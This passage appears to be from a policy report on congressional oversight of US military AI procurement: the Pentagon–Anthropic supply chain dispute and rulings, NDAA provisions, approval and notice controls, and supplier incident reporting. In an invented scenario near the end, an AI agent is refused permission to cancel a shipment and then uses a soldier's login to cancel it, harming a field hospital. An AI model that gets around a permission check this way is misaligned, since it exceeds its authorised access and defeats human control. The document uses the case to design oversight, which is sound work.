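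Congress voted on none of these steps, although it provides the money.

| Decision | Who makes it | What Congress sees |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend | Congress, starting from the president's request | Budget lines, which may not show AI subscriptions separately |
| Standard contract terms | The defence secretary; for civilian agencies, the president's budget office | The memo, once it is out |
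| Supplier and price | The Pentagon's AI office; for civilian agencies, a central buyer or the agency itself | Usually the public announcement |
| Approval to run on government networks | Security officials and testers | Results, if a committee asks for them |
| Use in operations | Commanders, under department policy | Little, apart from certain notices about autonomous weapons |
| Excluding a supplier as a security risk | The defence secretary | A written notice with reasons |

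### Civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, writes the purchasing rules for civilian agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier, for example by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. It also bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. These protections do not cover national security systems, where dependence could do the most damage. A second memorandum, M-26-04, issued in December 2025, carries out an executive order against "woke AI" by requiring contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

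The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates bulk deals that any agency can use. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their models for $1. Anthropic's deal covered all three branches of government, so Congress could have become a customer too. Few agencies would refuse that price, and committees are unlikely to notice it in a budget. Members should ask what the product will cost when the offer ends, because staff may rely on it by then. In March 2026 GSA also proposed a standard clause, much like the Pentagon's, that would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose.

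A 2022 law requires most civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. These lists help a committee find out where an agency uses AI, but they include little about the terms of purchase.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

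The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as too dangerous to use.

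Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders cannot rely on a tool if its maker may object to how they use it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Thayer's statement was for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits only if the department called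 them in real time to ask. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and the Pentagon feared the company might train its objections into a later version of the model.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in November Michael complained more broadly to CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, only the two limits were still in dispute. He may have meant earlier terms that Anthropic had agreed to drop.

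Anthropic argued that its tests did not show Claude to be reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing surveillance law predates what AI can do. For example, federal agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A model could combine such records into profiles of millions of people, which analysts could not do by hand. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

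Anthropic also had a good answer to the fear that it might interfere during an operation. Once it had delivered the government version of Claude, it could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government eventually stopped relying on that fear and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But this lack of access also weakens Anthropic's own position, because a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model on a classified network cannot tell whether the customer is keeping to the limits.

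### Two laws, two outcomes

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. One statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

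On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first statute. She found that "adversary" was aimed at covert attacks and did not cover a company arguing openly over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties, and that Claude posed no greater technical risk than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

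On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 act. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that a developer "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the developer's motive. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term rather than for its views.

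The two courts were interpreting different statutes, so both could be right about the word each had to interpret, but they cannot both be right about the government's motive. The California ruling gives a fuller account of the facts they share. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users more than once. The California district court explained that in one such case the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. It also noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

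The appeals court's reading gives a defence secretary a great deal of power, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company could become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the court readily accepted his word on that. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the designation. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

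Congress could clarify the law without waiting for the courts to settle what it meant. It could use the narrower wording in both statutes if it meant to cover only sabotage, or explicitly authorize officials to exclude a supplier over contract terms after giving the supplier a hearing. The Pentagon can already decline to buy from a company it finds difficult, and nobody in either case disputed that.

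Congress also missed an earlier chance to intervene. Under § 3252, the defence secretary must tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that did not discuss any milder measures. The regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company. According to the California ruling, Congress did not ask for more information. A notice requirement is of little use unless committee staff check the notices against the statute.

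Anthropic's products remain excluded from defence work for now. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove them and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take this case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

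### Who should set the limits

The advantage of putting limits in a supplier's contract is that the developer knows better than anyone where its model fails. But Anthropic's managers are unelected, and a contractual limit restrains the government only if every capable supplier insists on it. Otherwise the government can buy from a company that sets fewer limits. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and by May eight companies had signed for lawful use.

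Department policy can reflect military experience, and officials can update it quickly. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this standard, a commander may assess the situation and release a weapon that then chooses its own targets, without a person approving each shot. But the directive is a weak limit on the secretary, who can change it. The department can also waive parts of it, and the June presidential memorandum ordered a revision within 90 days.

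The "any lawful use" term makes the legislature's role more important because it lets the department use a system in any way Congress has not prohibited. Members who think a machine should never decide to kill someone, or that agencies should not build profiles of Americans in bulk, need to write those prohibitions into law because they cannot expect a supplier to prevent such uses.

Critics usually object that statutes are slow and rigid, and that a badly drafted ban could stop the military from using even ordinary systems such as automatic missile defences. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. An expiry date makes sense for technical rules, but less sense for the basic prohibition, which could lapse merely because Congress was deadlocked. It would be safer to make the prohibition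 permanent and put an expiry date on the exceptions.

A contract can still require a developer to disclose the tasks on which its own tests show that the model is unreliable. If the department uses the model for one of those tasks anyway, a named official should record why. Under such a rule, commanders and committees would have received Anthropic's evidence about autonomous weapons as a warning, without the company gaining any say over operations. A developer that still objected could decline to sell.

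### Four sections of the FY2026 NDAA

Congress had already begun writing rules for military AI in the FY2026 NDAA, which contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Four of its sections use quite different methods.

| Section | What it does | Who sets the standard | Main dates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Security requirements for AI suppliers | The Pentagon, from a list of threats in the law | Status report due 16 June 2026 | Leaves the balance between speed and security to a department that favours speed |
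| 1532 | Bans certain foreign AI | Congress, with waivers | None needed to start the ban | Named companies can date quickly |
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing AI models | The Pentagon | Framework due June 2027; assessments due January 2028 | Vague terms, a high user threshold and late deadlines |
| 1535 | A senior committee on future AI | The committee itself | Set up by 1 April 2026; report due 31 January 2027 | No staff or budget of its own |

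Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to work with industry and universities on a security framework for AI. The framework must address dangers including insider threats and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. To apply the framework to contractors, the Pentagon must then change its purchasing regulations "or take other similar action", which could let officials choose something weaker than a regulation.

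The section also makes the Pentagon weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits. This is reasonable in principle, since a rule that drove away every good supplier would not make anyone safer. But the January strategy memo had largely settled the question in favour of speed before the department weighed the two. Basumallik and colleagues advise Congress to check that the analysis is rigorous. The main date they give is for a status report, which the Pentagon could submit without having finished the work.

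Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from buying or using AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer, two linked Chinese companies, and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The research waiver is useful because analysts need to test foreign models to understand them.

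This section is the clearest of the four about what it is meant to stop. Its broad category of countries also keeps it useful when company names go out of date. Products with mixed origins are harder to classify. Developers in any country can download an open Chinese model, retrain it and sell the result under an American brand. A ban based on origin should say whether it covers such products, and suppliers should have to declare which models they built on.

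Section 1533 creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to write a common framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses, along with guidelines for future purchases. The framework must cover performance, testing, documentation, security and the department's ethical principles. Congress wisely did not set pass marks, but it left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. It also told the team to set the level of assessment by "ultimate use case-based risk" without saying what makes a use risky. This vagueness will make it hard for a congressional committee to show that the department has failed to comply.

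The duty to assess existing systems covers only "major" ones, defined as those with at least 500 users in the department each year, and excludes systems used solely for research and testing. It would cover a chatbot that helps 600 people fill in expense claims but might not cover a tool that helps 40 officers choose targets, though the tool's mistakes would matter far more. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems may well have few users, and that the section does not make clear how the department will assess them.

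The team had to be in place by 1 June 2026, but its framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028, two years after the law passed. By then the Pentagon may have replaced many of the models it was using when Congress wrote the section. The long wait is also hard to explain because, according to the California ruling, the Pentagon and cloud providers already tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and the team can start from those tests. The section's best feature is a duty to brief the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone, which lets members ask for changes before the framework is final.

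Section 1535 set up the AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at any mental task. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include senior officers from each service, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The committee must study how commanders would keep control of such systems, including how people could override them, and what resources the defence department would need.

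The steering committee's members have the authority to change policy but very little time. The law requires them to meet only once every three months, so they may have met only three or four times before their report is due. The section gives them no staff or money, and they may pass the work to subordinates who cannot settle disagreements between the services. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, no public document showed whether it existed, and the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the plans, and such attention might prompt the Pentagon to act if it has neglected the committee.

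The report is due on 31 January 2027, four weeks after the new Congress meets. The steering committee then continues until the end of 2027 with nothing further to deliver. During those 11 months, the new chairs of the armed services committees could call the steering committee's leaders to a hearing and ask which recommendations they have put into effect.

### The FY2027 bill

The House version of the next NDAA would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon. MeriTalk reports that the programme would identify, track, analyse and fix problems at every stage from development to operation. This would fill a gap left by Section 1533, since an assessment made before deployment cannot record what goes wrong afterwards. The programme's value will depend on how the final text defines an incident. If the definition covers only harm, the department will not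 learn from cases where a model failed to follow an instruction but caused no damage.

Other provisions encourage speed. Basumallik and colleagues found measures in the House and Senate texts on using AI agents "at scale and speed" and on competition in AI purchasing. An agent can take many actions before anyone reviews them, so a deadline for deploying agents should come with a duty to log what they do and a way to stop them. The House text would also give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy on autonomous weapons to include procedures for identifying the commander who authorises, supervises and can end an attack. The Senate text sets out much more of the policy in law. The House approach would probably be easier to pass, but it lets the department decide what the commander must do.

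None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that staff of the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise in November. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, expects Congress to settle the NDAA and the defence spending bill together. If Congress does not do so by 3 January, Democratic chairs will start again. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House committee, has said he wants to examine contracts awarded to private companies.

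Banks and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a separate bill that would make the Pentagon's largest AI contractors report security incidents and worrying model behaviour.

### Outcomes, standards and deadlines

Drafters must choose whether to require a result or a method. Much of Section 1533 requires documents and structures. The Pentagon could meet those requirements and still give soldiers an unreliable model. A rule about results would bar units from using an AI system to recommend targets until testers independent of the supplier and the programme office have shown that it stays within a stated error rate. The department could then choose its own tests and paperwork. Congress should require a method only where the method is the protection, as with independent testing or a human decision before an attack.

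Congress can write the standard into the law or let an agency set it. When the department sets it, as it should for a permitted error rate, Congress can still list what officials must consider. For "use case-based risk", the list might include how much harm a mistake could do, whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it, and whether the system can act on its own. Section 1533 could then cover any system rated high-risk on those factors, as well as any with 500 users.

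A fixed calendar date suits a report better than a test. Tests should be due before a system's first use in operations and after each change of model or use. When Congress sets a date, it can ask for a basic version early. The Pentagon, for example, could have written an interim framework within six months, applied it to its most dangerous systems, and then improved it with experience.

Deadlines also need a consequence. Section 1535 specifies none if the steering committee never meets. Section 1509 of the same act restricts money for a command-and-control programme until the secretary provides a framework for guiding its investments and measuring its progress. This gives officials a strong reason to finish the framework, but it can also delay equipment that troops need. The restriction should therefore apply to new purchases or the leadership's own budget, not to systems already in use.

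### Paying for the work

If an office is given a duty but no money for it, that work competes with everything else the office has to do. The steering committee has to borrow its staff from other offices. Even a well-funded programme can be held up by a delay in the spending bill. The Pentagon is working under a temporary funding law that runs until 11 December and generally prevents it from starting new programmes. If Congress wants independent tests of AI, it could let the department spend a fixed share of each contract on them. One per cent of a $200 million contract would provide up to $2 million, and the testing budget would grow as the department bought more.

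The source of the money also affects who can supervise it. The administration asked for $46 billion through budget reconciliation for government-owned AI infrastructure, such as data centres. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. House appropriators called the wider plan "risky and uncoordinated", partly because reconciliation involves different committees and timetables. Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the administration's requests into the ordinary spending bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

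Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has acknowledged that a large reconciliation bill for defence is probably no longer viable. Relying on ordinary spending bills instead should help oversight, because the appropriations committees review them every year. The committees should ask for a separate budget line for AI infrastructure. Government-owned computers could make the Pentagon less dependent on a supplier's cloud service, though not on its models.

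### Keeping a way out

The break with Anthropic was an unplanned test of how quickly the government could stop using a supplier. Civilian offices mostly managed it fast, and the Treasury removed Claude from its systems within a week. Three days after the president's order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had not listed them beforehand. Stopping is evidently harder where a model has become part of military work. The Pentagon allowed itself six months, and it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

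The presidential memorandum's call for several suppliers is a good start. However, the Pentagon has fewer than eight real alternatives, because one of the eight companies, Oracle, is better known for its cloud services than for its own models. Having two suppliers also gives little protection if all the department's software works with only one of them.

Congress could apply OMB's civilian protections to national security systems by statute. The contract for any AI system that a unit depends on should let the government take its data, instructions and test results in a form that another supplier can use. The department should regularly run a second model on the same work and tell the committees how long a switch would take and what it would cost. The added expense would not be worth it for a minor office tool. For a system that supports combat, the department should have to show that the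 second model works before it signs a long contract for the first.

Suppliers also need some protection. A company that could lose all its government business for refusing one term may accept terms it believes are unsafe and keep quiet about its model's faults. Congress could provide that openly refusing a contract term in good faith is not in itself a supply chain risk. Officials could still buy from someone else, and could exclude a supplier if they had evidence of sabotage.

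## Choosing between approval, notification and later review

A legislature that has written a rule for military AI must also decide how closely to supervise the officials who apply it. It can require a vote before each deployment, or wait for an auditor's report that may arrive two years later. The table lists five controls, starting with the one that leaves managers the least discretion.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it costs | How it decays into paperwork |
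|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A deployment that Congress would reject | Weeks or months of delay, floor time and expert staff | Congress approves broad categories, or whatever officials send it |
| Notice with a waiting period | A deployment that officials cannot defend when members ask about it | Days or weeks of delay, and staff who can read the notice in time | Officials claim the emergency exception, or nobody reads the notice before time runs out |
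| Prompt notice after the event | A second event of the same kind | No delay, but some staff time on both sides | Notices grow vague and nobody asks a follow-up question |
| Periodic certification | Neglect of duties that a named person has to vouch for | No delay, but regular work for the supplier and the department | The signer copies the last certificate |
| Audit | The same mistake in later programmes | No delay, but a year or more of auditors' time | Officials agree with the recommendations and do not carry them out |

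Because Congress has little floor time and few experts, it usually makes sense to choose the weakest control that still works before the harm becomes permanent. Members may be tempted to choose the strongest one because it looks the most serious.

### Protected use cases

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, has published a detailed case for prior approval. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress designate "protected use cases", areas of government work in which officials could deploy an AI system only after Congress had approved that system.

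The argument starts with the soldiers and civil servants whom AI might replace. They can refuse an unlawful order, and they have reason to, because they can be prosecuted for obeying it. An AI system might obey every order and do the work of a whole department. The Senate confirms department heads because they have so much power. O'Keefe argues that if a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of its head. Congress cannot foresee every design decision, but it can judge a finished system, much as senators judge a nominee.

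The process would have six steps:

1. Congress lists the protected uses. O'Keefe's candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI from those uses by default. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement without express permission.
3. Congress exempts low-risk systems, such as those built for one narrow task, along with all testing and development. It funds prototypes generously so that companies will take part despite the risk of a refusal.
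4. When a system is ready, the president sends Congress a specific proposal. It covers the models, safeguards and test results, who may use the system and for what, and which later changes officials may make.
5. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes an ordinary law permitting that deployment, perhaps with an expiry date. The ban still applies to every other system.
6. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

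O'Keefe gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It might find thousands of real offences. A government could also use it against political opponents while ignoring offences by its friends, and defendants rarely prove selective prosecution. Later review would come too late for anyone already imprisoned as a result.

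The exemption for testing is the most obvious loophole, since an agency could call a deployment a pilot and run it on real suspects. O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent this. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in June, has a useful definition. It exempts testing only "in a controlled environment", which would probably not cover a pilot on real cases.

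### What *INS v. Chadha* allows

Congress cannot let one chamber or a committee block a deployment by its own vote, though it might prefer that quicker method. The Supreme Court ruled it out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had decided not to deport him. The law let either chamber cancel such a decision, and the House did so in 1975. The court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed a person's legal rights. Legislation has to pass both chambers and go to the president to sign or veto.

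Two designs remain lawful. Congress can ban a use until a new law permits it, as O'Keefe proposes, or it can let officials go ahead after a waiting period unless a new law stops them. The difference matters most when Congress is deadlocked, because a ban stays in force but a waiting period runs out and officials can use the system. Under a waiting period, even a united majority may fail to stop them, because the president can veto the new law. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

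The law creating the ban in O'Keefe's design would need either the signature of the president whose powers it limited or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

### Delay and a Congress that may not cope

Requiring a separate bill for each AI deployment could cause long delays, because Congress struggles to pass even the bills it has to pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal year 2025 was the first in which the military ran on temporary funding all year. In November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* warned that the risk of another such year had risen.

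O'Keefe answers that testing can continue in the meantime, and that an approval can permit later changes in advance, such as security fixes. Advance permission would help with small updates, but probably less with a new model, which may behave quite differently.

Gillibrand's bill handles delay better. It would ban most autonomous weapons but let the defence secretary ask Congress to permit a particular one. Members would have 30 days to introduce a resolution of approval, and the armed services committees could hold it for at most 20 days. The Senate could then debate it for no more than ten hours, so a minority could not filibuster it. A vote could come within about two months. The approval would expire after three years, and renewal would require the secretary to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

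This faster procedure has two drawbacks. Members could not amend the resolution, so they would lose the negotiation that O'Keefe values. The secretary's justification and the limits on the weapon's use would be in a classified annex, so voters would have little basis for judging how their representatives voted.

The other main objection is that Congress is too divided and too uninformed about AI to make these decisions well. O'Keefe replies that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of troops and their daily rations. That precedent shows Congress has the authority to make such decisions, but the Packard Commission's findings suggest it often makes them badly. O'Keefe also proposes a new congressional office with technical experts, security clearances and separate staff for each party, though he concedes that the office is unlikely to wake Congress "from its current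 slumber".

The case for prior approval depends on which mistake would be worse. Some crimes go unsolved for longer if Congress wrongly delays a system for investigating citizens, but people may die if it wrongly delays a missile defence system. Prior approval therefore suits the first kind of system much better, and it will work only if Congress keeps the list of protected uses short.

### Notice before deployment

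For less extreme cases, Gillibrand's bill would require the defence secretary to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first operational use of each category of "high-consequence" AI, such as tools that recommend targets. The notice would summarise the tests and safeguards and identify the people accountable for the system.

Congress cannot normally pass a law in 15 days, but the notice requirement makes officials finish the tests and name someone responsible before a fixed date, and it lets members ask questions while the plan can still change. But the duty to notify applies to categories rather than individual tools, so a second targeting tool might need no notice. The secretary could also cite "extraordinary circumstances" and notify the committees 48 hours after deployment. Exceptions like this can defeat the purpose of a waiting period, as when the Trump administration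 declared an emergency over Iran to avoid the usual wait for the 2019 arms sales.

### Section 1061 and notice after the event

Congress chose a lighter control for waivers of the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before troops use it. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need".

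Section 1061 of the FY2026 NDAA requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is likely to last, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. It must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex.

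This takes little effort and never delays an urgent deployment. However, troops could use the weapon for a month before any member heard about the waiver, and a short operation might be over by then. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon also does not have to tell the committees when it extends a waiver, and that the separate annual reports, which Congress requires until 2029, might omit an old waiver. They suggest an update at each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date. Congress could also ask for a short account of how the weapon performed, which section 1061 does not require.

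The section covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by renaming the policy. The Pentagon could still rewrite the policy so that fewer weapons need a review, and it would then issue fewer waivers. A 2023 law partly addresses this by requiring a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

Section 1061 does not cover other departments' waivers. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security can now waive even the department's list of prohibited uses, provided the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. Congress should require notice of these waivers too, because the department's work affects people inside the United States.

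### The Banks–Gillibrand bill and supplier certification

Officials cannot give notice of faults that only the supplier knows about. On 29 September 2026, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report to it. The bill would cover companies whose Pentagon AI contracts total $100 million or more. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports a second condition, that the company, or the developer of a model it uses, has spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years.

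Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their model weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would also report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days.

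The seven days begin only when the company discovers that the problem is material, so the company could spend a long time debating whether it is material without breaking the rule. Starting the seven days when the company finds the problem, and accepting a rough first report, would be safer.

After receiving a 72-hour notice, the defence secretary would have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The Vanguard USA mentions no such duty for the slower reports on vulnerabilities. Gillibrand's June bill is stronger here because it would send the committees notice of both kinds of incident. It also covers incidents that the Pentagon discovers itself, which matters on classified networks that suppliers cannot see into. A House bill on AI developers in general would give the Commerce Department only 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, according to Gladewater Mirror's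 *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a much weaker version in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats and report to Congress by July 2028.

Certification can push a company to keep checking its own security, particularly if an executive signs and could face penalties for a false statement. But it can easily become routine. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, said AI could draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. That is a real saving if the report is useful, but a report that takes almost no work to write no longer shows that anyone examined the subject. Each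 certificate should therefore state what has changed since the last one and include the supporting records.

### Audit

An audit interferes least with managers, and it can reveal what nobody chose to report. In October 2026 GAO published a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to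 describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Even so, a rule requiring notice of incidents will achieve little where nobody is watching for them.

The review began with a request in the 2024 Senate report on the FY2025 NDAA, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), so the answer took about two years.

Carrying out the recommendations may take longer still. GAO found that the responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts and recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage. The Pentagon agreed, although its officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. An earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce, is also still open, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on it. Committees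 could do this for any important recommendation still open after a year.

### A hypothetical contract under all five controls

In this invented example, the Army signs a $150 million contract for an AI agent that orders supplies and reroutes shipments for units overseas. It plans to start using the agent on 1 March 2029 and replaces the underlying model on 1 May, 1 September and 1 December. On 10 July the Army and the supplier discover that the system refused the agent permission to cancel a shipment, and that the agent then used a soldier's login to cancel it. The cancellation left a field hospital short of blood.

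The table assumes that Congress has adopted all five controls, with the deadlines in the two Senate bills, and that the Pentagon passes the supplier's certificates to the committee.

| Date | Control or event | What the committee knows | What it could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Army requests approval | Test results for the first model, its planned use and its safeguards | Everything, including whether the Army uses the agent at all |
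| 14 February | Notice, 15 days before use | Final safeguards and who is accountable | Details that the Army agrees to change; stopping it would take a new law |
| 1 March | First model in use; first certificate | The supplier's security measures | The Army's plans for testing later models |
| 1 May | Second model in use | Nothing new | Nothing, because it has had no warning |
| 30 May | Second certificate | That the model changed 29 days ago | Tests for the next replacement |
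| 10 July | Incident discovered | Nothing | Nothing |
| 20 July | Deadline for the Pentagon's notice | A first account of the incident | Whether the agent keeps its powers, if the Army listens or Congress cuts its funding |
| 28 August | Third certificate | What the supplier says it has fixed | Tests of the third model, which arrives in four days |
| 26 November | Fourth certificate | How the third model has performed for 86 days | Very little, because the fourth model arrives in five days |
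| 2031 | Audit | How the Army managed all four models | The next contract |

The wording of the approval matters most, because approving only the first model would require Congress to vote three more times within nine months, while approving the agent in general would give it no say over the later models. A sensible compromise would let the Army replace the model without another vote if the new one passed the same tests and gained no new powers.

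Who is notified of the incident, and when, also depends on how the supplier classifies it. Notice of a national security incident has to reach the Pentagon by 13 July and the committee by 20 July. If the supplier called it worrying behaviour instead, the supplier would have until 17 July to report it, and under the Banks–Gillibrand bill the committee might never hear about it.

### Better triggers than cost and schedule

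By the end of 2029 the Army in this example has spent what it planned and received every model on time. A cost report would show no problems, and Nunn-McCurdy would not apply to a contract of this size.

A Just Security article argues that cost and schedule have worked reasonably well as measures of progress for satellites and buildings, which have clear stages and a definite end. AI development moves back and forth between stages, and the goal may change once developers learn what the system can do. The article suggests judging how quickly a team delivers useful improvements and fixes faults, and briefing the intelligence committees in closed session twice a year. These measures suit software better, but a team can deliver improvements every week to a system that is unsafe for its purpose.

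The $100 million threshold in the Banks–Gillibrand bill is based on cost. Like the 500-user threshold in section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA, it could miss a small but dangerous targeting tool, so Congress should add a test based on use to both thresholds.

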